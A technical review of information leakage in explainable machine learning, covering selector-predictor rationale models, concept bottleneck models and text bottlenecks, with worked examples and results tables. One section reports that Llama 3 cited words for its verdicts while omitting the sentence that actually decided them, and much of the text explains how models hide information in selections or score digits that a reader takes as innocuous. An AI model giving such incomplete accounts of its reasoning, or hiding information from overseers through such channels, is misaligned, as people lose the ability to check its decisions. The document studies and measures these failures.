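Showing different bits for different inputs helps here, because x_2 doesn't matter when x_1 = 0. The limit used for comparison closely approximates the smallest error a leak-free system could achieve for each average number of bits shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit, so their selections must have carried extra information. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits. SUWR's error came close to the limit but did not fall below it.

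Leak-free selection doesn't always reduce accuracy on new data. Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested five methods on the three artificial datasets where the 11th input determines which of the other ten matter. SUWR selected this branching input every time and had the highest AUC on all three datasets. On the first, its AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE, which selected the branching input only 56% of the time. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leaks give a system more ways to overfit its training data. However, 20% of the inputs SUWR selected on the first dataset were irrelevant, and it has to run the selector separately for each step.

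### Releasing the choice on purpose

If engineers don't want to show more inputs, or need a selector that reads everything, they can treat the selection as declassification and state that the answer depends on which positions were chosen as well as on the values there.

The amount that a deterministic selector actually reveals through its choice varies from case to case. When it shows values a at positions v, the choice adds

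−log2 P(s(x) = v | x_v = a) bits

to what the values reveal. The choice rules out every input that has those values but would have led to a different selection. If half of the inputs remain, measured by probability, that is one bit. In the leaking three-bit system, each choice reveals one bit, namely c. A self-determined selection reveals zero bits, because the probability is 1.

The log2 N limit for N possible outcomes applies to the average over all cases, so an X-ray system that must choose one of four preset regions adds at most 2 bits of information on average. Engineers can enforce such a limit by restricting the number of options the selector has. Gouni and colleagues' modules would suit this design, because the selection could leave the selector's module only through a function that checks that it is one of the allowed options.

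A selection can leak little on average and still reveal a lot about some people. Suppose a selector shows page 7 of a medical file only for the one patient in 1,000 who has a certain disease, and page 1 for everyone else, and neither page mentions the disease. The choice reveals about 0.01 bits on average, but for the patient with the disease it reveals the whole diagnosis, about 10 bits.

### Choosing a condition for explanations or security

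Self-determination is often too strict a requirement for explanations. Suppose a selector shows the word in a review that most strongly indicates the reviewer's opinion. It has to check that no other word is stronger before choosing "excellent". Changing an unselected word to "dreadful" may therefore change the selection, so the selection is not self-determined. The selector probably encodes too, because a review in which "excellent" is the strongest word is more likely to be positive than a typical review containing "excellent". Yet many readers would find this highlight useful, provided they understood that it also implies no other word in the review is stronger.

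A better condition for explaining a particular selector-predictor system uses the system's own answer as the label. Puli and colleagues distinguish such explanations of a model from explanations of data, where the label comes from the world. Suppose the system is deterministic, so its answer is f(v, a) whenever the selector shows values a at positions v. Non-encoding then requires the answer to be f(v, a) for almost every input with those values, even if the selector would choose other positions for it. Changes outside the selection therefore don't alter the answer, except perhaps for inputs that have zero probability.

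This is noninterference for the predictor in use, and it allows some selections that self-determination forbids. For example, noise might determine whether the selector adds a page number that the predictor ignores. Any change to the predictor would require checking the guarantee again, whereas self-determination covers every predictor.

For security, non-encoding with respect to an ordinary label is too weak. In the example with the fourth coin, d could be the result of an HIV test. The selector would reveal it in every case and still count as non-encoding, because d carries no information about the label. The condition also depends on the population. If d were correlated with the label at another hospital, the same selector would be encoding there.

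Self-determination avoids both problems, but only if it holds for every input the system accepts, including ones that never appear in the data. An example from Oosterhuis and colleagues can be applied to the form with three boxes. A selector that shows only the ticked box leaks nothing as long as every form has exactly one tick, because the other two boxes must be empty. If an attacker submits a form with two ticks, the selector has to choose between them, and its choice can depend on the box it hides.

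## Training and scoring methods that target selection leakage

A selector that reads one input at a time cannot leak, but most selectors read all the inputs before they choose. Such a selector can encode information in its choices, but this helps only if the predictor can decode it. For example, picking a certain pixel to signal "seven" is useless if the predictor never learns what that choice means. Several methods therefore try to keep the predictor from learning the code, or measure how much information the selection leaks.

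### Training on random selections

EVAL-X is the separate network with which Jethani and colleagues tested how well L2X's pixels alone predict the digit. They train it in three steps:

1. Take a training example and toss a fair coin for each input, blanking the inputs that land tails.
2. Train the network to predict the label from the remaining values.
3. Repeat with new examples and new tosses.

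The coin flips are independent of the example, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about the label. With d inputs there are 2^d equally likely patterns, and the training objective averages one term per pattern. The network's input shows which positions are blank, so the network can maximise each term separately. Each term is largest when the network outputs the true probability P(y | x_v = a), where v is the set of visible positions and a their values.

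In the three-bit example, c decides whether the label follows a or b. A perfectly trained EVAL-X that receives only a = 1 gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, whereas a jointly trained predictor gives it 0.9.

REAL-X uses a network of this kind as its predictor. It trains the selector to maximise the same score as in joint training, with a penalty of λ for each selected input. But the predictor cannot adapt to the selector's choices, because they are never used in its training.

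On the three artificial datasets with a branching input, REAL-X selected that input in 100% of cases, compared with 24% to 62% for the jointly trained methods. But it selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE (up to 10.7% of its selections, against 3.1%). On handwritten digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and a separate EVAL-X network identified 86.7% of the digits from the pixels REAL-X selected. EVAL-X identified 11.4% from the single pixels L2X selected.

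Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These ranks are good evidence that REAL-X picks medically sensible regions, but weak evidence against leakage, because a selector could choose between two sensible regions based on something elsewhere in the image.

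### The hidden branch can survive

Even if the predictor ignores the selector's code, the system's output may still depend on hidden inputs. When a = 1, b = 0 and the selector shows only the relevant bit, REAL-X's predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 if c = 1 and 0.3 if c = 0. Changing the hidden bit c flips the predicted label, so noninterference fails even though the predictor has learned every probability perfectly.

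Whether REAL-X prefers to hide c depends on λ. In natural logarithms, showing c and the relevant bit earns

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − 2λ = −0.325 − 2λ,

while showing only the relevant bit earns

0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 − λ = −0.441 − λ.

Hiding c therefore scores better whenever λ is above 0.116, though this threshold varies between datasets. On the artificial datasets, Jethani and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy, which was 0.05 or 0.1 for REAL-X, so the perfect selection rate partly reflects a mild penalty. For the digits and X-rays, they chose the smallest selections that kept accuracy within 5% of a network given the full image, which puts more pressure on the selector to omit inputs.

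### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues ask whether a score can detect encoding. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding selector can reach the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR and FRESH fail both tests. In Puli and colleagues' analysis, both methods remove the selected inputs, train a new predictor on the rest, and give the selector a good score if that predictor does badly. In the three-bit example, the leaking selector removes the relevant bit. The remaining two bits carry no information about the label, so the new predictor can do no better than chance, and the leaking selector gets the best possible score. Filling the gaps better, as ROAD does, would not change this, because the blanks do not cause the failure.

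EVAL-X passes the weak test when the score is the average log probability it gives to the true label. To reach the best possible score, the shown values must support the same prediction as the whole input. Nothing else about the input, including which positions the selector chose, can then add information about the label. But EVAL-X fails the strong test:

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
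|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant bit | no | −0.325 |
| only the relevant bit | yes | −0.441 |
| always a | no | −0.611 |
| always c | no | −0.693 |

Puli and colleagues prove that no selector limited to one bit can score higher than the one that leaks. Weak detection is useful only when the optimum can be reached, and requiring short explanations often makes that impossible.

If the score is accuracy, EVAL-X can fail even the weak test. Given only a = 1, it answers 1 because 0.7 is more than half. With the leaking selector, it is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three bits. Puli and colleagues found this failure in simulations for both accuracy and AUC, the measures Jethani and colleagues reported. A very low result, such as 11.4% for L2X, is therefore good evidence of a code, but a high one, such as 86.7% for REAL-X, cannot rule one out.

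*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this gap with a method that picks words from film reviews by how strongly they are associated with the label a model has already predicted. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, high enough that the test did not detect the encoding.

### Adding a penalty for the leak

To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

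STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × average of I(E_v; y | x_v = a).

As in the definition of encoding, E_v indicates whether the selector chose exactly the positions v. The information term measures how much the choice reveals about the label to someone who already knows the shown values. Its average is zero exactly when the selector does not encode.

For the leaking three-bit selector, the term is about 0.102 nats. With α = 20, the weight that Puli and colleagues used throughout, the score is −0.441 − 20 × 0.102, or about −2.48. A non-encoding selector has no penalty, and the values it shows predict the label at least as well as no information would. With two equally common labels, its score is at least −ln 2, or about −0.69, so a selector that scores lower must be encoding.

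The theorem behind STRIPE-X covers any given encoding selector, provided α is large enough for that selector. Smaller leaks require a larger α, so a fixed α can miss them. With α = 20, for example, a selector with an EVAL-X score of −0.441 has a STRIPE-X score above −0.69 if its leak is below 0.0126.

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches, with colour on the left and two animal photographs on the right. The label is the upper animal if the colour is blue and the lower animal if it is red. Higher scores are better in every column.

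| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour and the deciding photograph | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| one colour patch for "dog", the other for "cat" | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch that best supports the full-image prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| only the deciding photograph | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

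ROAR gives two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X ranks those two above the selector that always shows the lower photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding selectors above all the others.

The researchers then ran REAL-X on these images and allowed it to show one patch. For every image in the dataset, it showed only the deciding photograph and hid the colour. In a simulation with a limit of one input, it hid the branching input in at least 80% of cases. For binary inputs, the researchers computed the best-scoring selection for each possible input directly, so the leak in that simulation came from the objective itself and not from poor training. This supports the view of Oosterhuis and colleagues that REAL-X improves the situation but "does not address the underlying problem".

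### Errors in the estimates

The theorems about EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume correct probabilities, but in practice trained networks estimate them. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 when two bits differ, and two other inputs are pure noise. Suppose the scoring network wrongly predicts 1 whenever it receives only the first noise input, and 0 whenever it receives only the second. A selector can then get a perfect score by showing the first noise input when the label is 1 and the second when the label is 0.

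REAL-X trains its selector to raise the predictor's score, so the selector will tend to find such errors. This probably explains much of the gap between REAL-X's 93.8% accuracy on digits and the 86.7% measured with EVAL-X. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X both trained on random selections with the same objective and would agree if both had reached the optimum, but the selector had adapted only to REAL-X's predictor.

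Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial datasets by training 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of the 11 inputs. EVAL-X's AUC was 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate networks' AUC. REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations, although L2X and INVASE switched ranks on one dataset.

This check is infeasible for digits because 784 pixels have about 10^236 subsets. The coin tosses keep about 392 pixels per image and almost never just one, so EVAL-X had to extrapolate when it scored L2X's single pixels. Its result for L2X is still credible because one pixel's brightness reveals little about a digit, but finer comparisons between very small selections are less reliable.

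STRIPE-X must also estimate the leak. A second network predicts from the shown values whether the selector chose those positions, once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice carries information about the label. In the animal test, if the colours are equally common and each photograph fully determines its animal, hiding the colour should leak about 0.216. The scores imply an estimate of (0.87 − 0.41)/20 = 0.023, about a tenth of that. The networks' predictions of the animal were evidently uncertain, since even the complete explanation scored −0.34 instead of 0. STRIPE-X still detected the selector's leak, but by a small margin.

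### Training against an attacker

A2I, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps joint training but adds the attacking selector described earlier. If the predictor has come to treat full stops as a positive sign, training works against this by alternating between two steps:

- The attacker learns to reverse the predictor's answers, for example by picking full stops from negative reviews.
- The predictor learns to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's words, while it and the ordinary selector continue their usual training.

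Full stops then become less useful to the ordinary selector. The risk is that the attacker picks real opinions, such as a word of praise in a negative review, and the predictor learns to disregard praise. Liu and colleagues work out how far this can go. Let P1 be the share of positive reviews that contain a phrase, and P2 the share of negative ones. If the selector picks the phrase from the positive reviews and the attacker picks it from the negative ones, the predictor does best to call it positive with probability

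(P1 + P2/2) / (P1 + P2).

Praise should appear at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so this is at least 0.75, and the predictor still classifies praise as positive.

However, the same formula applies to the full stop. If every review contains one, P1 = P2 = 1 and the probability is again 0.75, so the code can survive with lower confidence. A2I works by making real evidence more attractive, because praise five times as common in positive reviews gets a probability of 0.92, which allows better predictions than 0.75. The attacker's success rate of about 50% suggests that few such codes remained in the tests, but a failed attack does not prove that none remained.

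Liu and colleagues measured the gains by comparing the selected words with people's highlights, using F1, which is high only if most selected words are highlighted and most highlighted words are selected. A2I raised the F1 of Lei and colleagues' design in all 12 text comparisons, by 0.9 to 13.6 points. On beer appearance, with about a tenth of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. The text experiments used a single random seed. F1 also can't show whether the selector predicted the label first and then picked plausible words to match it.

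Earlier remedies also try to make a shared code less likely. One has the selector and predictor read text through the same encoder, so that each constrains the other. Another trains them at different learning rates. Others add a module that reads the full text, to keep the selector and predictor from relying on uninformative words. In Liu and colleagues' tests on beer reviews, the shared encoder beat the standard design in seven of nine comparisons, and adding A2I to the shared encoder improved results in all nine, by up to 6.9 points. These remedies change what training tends to produce but don't guarantee anything about the finished selector.

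### Random values instead of blanks

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) also train both networks together, but they replace unselected inputs with random values from the data, so the predictor can't identify them simply by checking for zeros. They consider REAL-X's predictor hard to train because it has to work with every possible subset of inputs.

Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden inputs given the shown ones, but this needs a further condition because a selector can also signal through the values the predictor receives. Suppose the only input is a fair bit, which is also the label. The selector shows the bit when it is 1 and replaces it with a coin toss when it is 0. The predictor receives a 0 only when the bit has been replaced, so the label can be inferred from a 0 even though the selector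 hid the input.

In practice they draw each replacement separately, because the conditional distribution is hard to model. This can produce impossible records, such as a six-year-old with a pension, which a predictor could learn to recognise. They argue that recognising such records is much harder than learning what a zero means, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated inputs. But their selector can also give inputs fractional weights. If an input has a weight of 0.1, the predictor receives 0.1 times the true value plus 0.9 times the random one, which is an explicit flow from an input that a reader would regard as unselected.

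### Language models that explain their own answers

STRIPE-X can score any explanation that consists of parts of the input, including the words a language model cites for its own answer. In that case, the architecture doesn't hide any of the input from the model, so STRIPE-X tests whether the cited words account for the answer.

Puli and colleagues had Llama 3 judge 10,000 artificial reviews and name the words behind each verdict. One began "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either kept the adjectives in place or reversed them, so it was a branching input that determined which adjective described the film. Llama 3 cited only "hollow" when the adjectives stayed in place and only "resplendent" when they were reversed. In more than 70% of the reviews, it cited the adjective that described the film and omitted the second sentence. For Llama 3's five most common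 selections, the STRIPE-X score was −0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

Llama 3 was prompted to include all the words it had looked at, but also to include as few words as possible. The second instruction may partly explain the omission.

Newer work mostly tests such explanations by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts text into a prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In training, it rewards the model for mentioning the insertion exactly when it changed the decision. Llama 3's explanations would do badly on such a test, because changing the second sentence reverses the verdict. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete when it omits something that affected the decision. Its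 method reduces these omissions without retraining, and it produced more faithful explanations than prompting alone across two datasets and several model families.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the inputs a model lists as important with the changes it proposes to reverse its answer. The two overlapped little for ChatGPT-5, even less for Llama-3.1, and more for Claude-4.6. Even a large overlap would be limited evidence, since both lists come from the model.

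*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and concludes that models' explanations do help. But an explanation can help on average and still omit a branching input. For example, someone who knows only that Llama 3 cited "hollow" could predict its verdict after most changes of adjective, but not after a change to the second sentence.

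*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit these explanations, partly because a model's output varies between runs and partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. Testers can handle the variation by sampling many runs. The second problem is harder to handle because results from a model that explains itself may not apply when the same model answers without explaining.

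## Concept and text bottlenecks

Selectors pass on parts of the input unchanged. A system can instead describe the input in terms that people understand, then answer from the description alone. A program that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, could first estimate how large the bone spurs are and how narrow the joint is, then compute the grade from those estimates without the image.

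In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built systems of this kind. One network, g, turns the input x into a score for each of several named concepts. A second network, f, predicts the label from those scores, so the output is f(g(x)). A user can read and correct the scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and f will recompute the label.

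The design guarantees that

if g(x) = g(x′), then f(g(x)) = f(g(x′)).

This is delimited release with g(x) as the released expression, so the label depends on the input only through the concept values. The label can still depend on more than what the concepts name, because the guarantee holds for every possible g, including one whose "bone spur" score also encodes something else.

### Extra digits

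Suppose a bird classifier gives each photograph a score for "red wing", and any score above 0.5 means the wing is red. The network could give species number 137 a score of 0.90137 and species number 42 a score of 0.90042. Both scores are correct about the wing, but f can recover the species from the last three digits. The usual 32-bit number format has 2^23 values from 0.5 up to 1, so one correct score can carry 23 bits of other information, more than the log2 200 ≈ 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

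Researchers call fractional scores soft concepts and yes-or-no values hard concepts. Soft concepts can leak even if nothing in training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and froze it. They then trained a second network to tell odd from even using only the two scores. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, because a score also reflects how far an image is from counting as a four or a five, and that varies with the digit's shape.

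A network can predict labels even from meaningless concepts if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by randomly dividing the space of possible images. Using 100 of these concepts, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 92.4% accuracy when given soft scores and 78.3% when given yes-or-no values.

Simple algebra explains part of this. If a network describes an image by two numbers, a and b, then the "concepts" a + b and a − b are enough to recover both. More generally, d independent weighted sums of d numbers are enough to recover them exactly. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that when developers add a bottleneck to a trained network, learned concepts are only marginally more accurate than the same number of random sums. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) spreads the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions. Separating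 the classes at each of the tree's m decision points then takes about m times as many random concepts. The tree makes accidental leaks less useful but does not rule them out.

### Joint training rewards the leak

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the networks:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the label from the concepts' true values.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's scores.
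- Joint training adjusts both networks to lower the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

On photographs of 200 bird species, independent and sequential training both gave an error rate of about 24%. Joint training lowered it to 19.9%, close to the 17.5% of an ordinary network. But joint training can change what the scores mean, because errors in the predicted label influence g.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the incentive with a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values cannot distinguish them. Suppose g scores every concept 0.99. It could lower "tail" to 0.98 for cats and "fur" to 0.98 for dogs, and f could then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. This raises the concept loss by ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, while the label loss can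 fall from ln 2, or about 0.69, almost to zero. The code can therefore reduce the total loss for any λ up to about 68. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for X-rays.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on knee X-rays by allowing only one concept at a time. They measured the root mean square error in the predicted arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3. Predicting the grade from one concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 with all ten concepts. For one concept, the error was 0.44 with joint training, 0.75 with sequential training, 0.79 with independent training and 0.80 with the true value. The jointly trained models must be using other information,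 because they predict the grade better from their estimate of a concept than the concept's true value allows.

Havasi and colleagues found an even larger mismatch on the bird photographs. With λ at 0.01, a jointly trained model named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all the concepts right in only 0.1%. Correcting the concepts also made such models worse, because replacing a predicted 0.98 with 1 erases the code that f relies on.

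### Yes-or-no concepts can name the class

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the extra digits, so each concept carries at most one bit. But the bird dataset has 112 concepts, which together can carry up to 112 bits. Eight bits are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code, because 2^8 = 256.

Concept accuracy would barely reveal such a code. Suppose g used eight of the 112 concepts for the code, got those right half the time by chance, and got the other 104 right every time. Its average concept accuracy would be 108/112, or 96.4%. Koh and colleagues' models scored between 96.6% and 96.9%.

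A network trained on the bird dataset doesn't need a deliberate code. To reduce errors in the annotations, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows have black wings, every crow counts as having them. Each species therefore has its own fixed list of concepts. A network can recognise the species first and then output that species' list, and every concept would count as correct, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of view.

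*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) compared these lists with annotators' records for each photograph and found that they agreed only 82% of the time. The best classifier trained on the records identified the species 37.5% of the time, whereas published models exceed 70%. Only one person annotated each photograph, so the records contain errors and 37.5% is not a firm ceiling. But restricting networks to small patches of the image lowered the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores from 72% to 43%, which suggests that much of the information came from evidence spread across the photograph. Even the restricted networks often used the head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail.

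The names of the concepts may not matter at all. In the system that *VLG-CBM* (2024) describes, software annotates the training images with concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced that system's concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the system still identified some birds correctly from just one or two of these phrases. The annotation depends on the image's class, so even a meaningless phrase can become a marker for that class.

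Some models described as hard also keep a use for the fractions. Havasi and colleagues' hard models treat each score as a probability, draw yes-or-no values at random, and average f's predictions over many draws. Suppose f says "cat" for fur without a tail, "dog" for a tail without fur, and gives each animal 50% otherwise. A cat with scores of 0.9 for fur and 0.8 for tail produces "fur, no tail" in 18% of draws and "tail, no fur" in 8%. The average probability of "cat" is then

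0.18 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.55.

If dogs get the opposite scores, their probability of "cat" is 0.45. The system can therefore tell the animals apart every time, even though they have the same true concepts. Havasi and colleagues train f and g independently, so training doesn't reward this code. Rounding each score once, with no random draws, removes the channel.

In tests on artificial data with uninformative concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that soft scores leaked information and that rounding them lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level expected without leakage. Rounding also prevented leakage when the system averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, but soft scores still leaked when averaged this way.

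Hard concepts used to reduce accuracy, but this loss may be disappearing. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) has the network choose among typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, instead of predicting each concept separately. This model was 72.4% accurate on the bird photographs, compared with 67.3% for a standard hard model and 67.5% for a soft one. Park found no leakage in tests. But Park trains on label predictions averaged over random draws, so training can reward the code in the cat example. On this dataset, a typical combination could also be the concept list of a single species.

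### Measuring the leak

A common measure asks whether a concept's score reveals more about the label than the concept's true value does. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, computes

max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true value; label)] / entropy(label))

for each concept and averages the results. A value of 0 suggests no leak.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. An energy-based model scored lowest, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A model that bypasses the bottleneck completely can therefore appear almost free of leakage.

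The average can also miss a code that is split between concepts. Let r be an irrelevant binary detail, such as whether the background is bright, and suppose the two labels are equally common for either value of r. One score's last digit could record r, and another's could record whether r differs from the label. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the label, so this leak would score 0, even though the two digits together determine the label.

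*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure for the bottleneck as a whole, based on how much better the learned concepts predict the label than their true values do. In one of its examples, a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Measures of this kind can detect split codes only if the classifier they use can learn them, so a result of zero means only that this particular classifier found nothing. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of its own measure.

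### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What is certain | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, each rounded once | at most one bit per concept | a code spread over several concepts |
| Independent training | the label loss never rewards g for a code | whatever the scores pick up from the rest of the image |
| Explicit side channel | with the channel off, f receives only the concept values | anything encoded in those values |
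| Noise added to scores with a limited range | a cap on the bits per score | signals too coarse for the noise to hide |
| Information penalty | nothing, since training only lowers an estimate | whatever training fails to remove |

An explicit side channel gives the model a separate place for information that the named concepts lack. Havasi and colleagues add up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values for the birds, which a user can leave out when making a prediction. They also report how complete the named concepts are:

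completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and input).

A score of 1 means the input adds no information about the label beyond the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts still worked well with a side channel, although Koh and colleagues had worried that the side channel would duplicate the named concepts and leave corrections with little effect.

It matters whether named concepts are hard or soft, because soft scores can carry information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a soft model jointly on a task that depended on three independent facts. The model had named concepts for two of the facts and an unnamed slot. The slot did not reliably learn the third fact, but each named score predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7, even though the true concepts were unrelated to it.

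### How much passes and which facts pass

Noise works by hiding small differences between scores. If scores range from −3 to 3 and the software adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a standard formula from information theory limits each score to

½ × log2(1 + 3²/1²) = 1.66 bits.

This is far below the 23 bits of the earlier example, but 112 such scores could still carry up to 186 bits.

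A tighter limit would still not determine which facts pass. A one-bit bottleneck labelled "red wing" could encode whether the wing is red, whether the bird is near water or whether the photograph was taken indoors, since each of these facts takes only one bit.

Koh and colleagues ran a test that shows the difference. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, gave each species its own kind of background during training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The independently trained model's error rate was 48%, compared with 24% on the original photographs. Some of the increase may come from the artificial images, but f never received the image, so any effect of the background had to pass through the concept scores. The bottleneck still helped, since an ordinary network's error rate was 63%.

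The classical information bottleneck, a method that compresses the input while keeping what predicts the label, would not solve this problem. The best compressed description is often a short code for the label itself, which is exactly the leak. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise a different quantity:

I(score; input | true value of the score's own concept).

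If the penalty is zero, the score depends on the input only through the concept it is named after. The penalty therefore restricts which information the score can carry, as well as how much. In practice, training adds noise to each score and pulls it towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

To test the method, they chose attributes that were useful for predicting the label and left them out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

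| Images | Measure | No penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | leak | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| | label accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | leak | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| | label accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | leak | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | label accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

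On the simple objects, the strong penalty removed the measurable leak, but accuracy collapsed because the concepts carry little information about the label. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed hardly any of the leak. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. One reason is that g makes mistakes. If g detects a red wing whenever the light is orange, its score carries information about the light, even if the score is binary.

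### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete and a model that uses only the named concepts will be inaccurate. With just 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values was 73.3% accurate.

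Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the larger model to predict the label after replacing every concept score with its true value, and the model then responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the independently trained model. Two independently trained models matched on about 4.5, and a larger model without the extra training matched on only 2.0.

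This is good evidence that a leaking model can still use its named concepts sensibly and accept corrections, but it does not restore the guarantee. The model's advantage of almost 26 percentage points came with 500 unnamed values, and a user cannot tell what information they carry. Espinosa Zarlenga considers a partial explanation useful, and it probably is for a birdwatcher, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know that a diagnosis ignored the patient's race.

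### Answering from a written explanation

Text can also serve as a bottleneck. One language model, the explainer, reads a question and writes an explanation. Another, the answerer, receives only the explanation. Any two questions that lead to the same explanation get the same answer, or the same probabilities of each answer if the answerer samples.

This is stronger than asking a model to explain an answer it reached with access to the whole question, as Llama 3 did with the film reviews, because here the answer has to come from the text. But the text can carry far more information than the answer requires. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 50-word explanation can carry up to 664 bits, and choosing among four answers takes only 2.

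The guarantee also doesn't cover how the explainer arrived at the text. If asked how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24, the explainer might write "17 × 24" and leave the calculation to the answerer, or it might work out the total itself and write "400 + 8" or "the answer is 408". All three texts satisfy the guarantee, but only "17 × 24" shows how the answer follows from the question. In the other two cases, the process is "predict, explain, predict", a variant of Jacovi and Goldberg's "predict, select, predict".

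*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a way to score explanations that takes such giveaways into account. A simulator, a model that stands in for a human reader, tries to predict another model's answer, once from the question alone and once with the explanation as well. The gain from an explanation is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. The score is

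½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those, the simulator's accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, while for the other 20 it falls from 50% to 40%. The overall gain is 30 percentage points, but the adjusted score is 15 because it averages the changes in the two groups with equal weight. A system can't get a high score just by stating its answer in most of its explanations. The paper does not treat every leaking explanation as bad, since a good reason can also make the answer obvious.

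The score suits models that see the question when they answer, but it fails for a strict text bottleneck, where the answerer sees only the explanation. If the simulator is as good as the answerer at reading the explanation, every explanation counts as leaking and the non-leaking group is empty.

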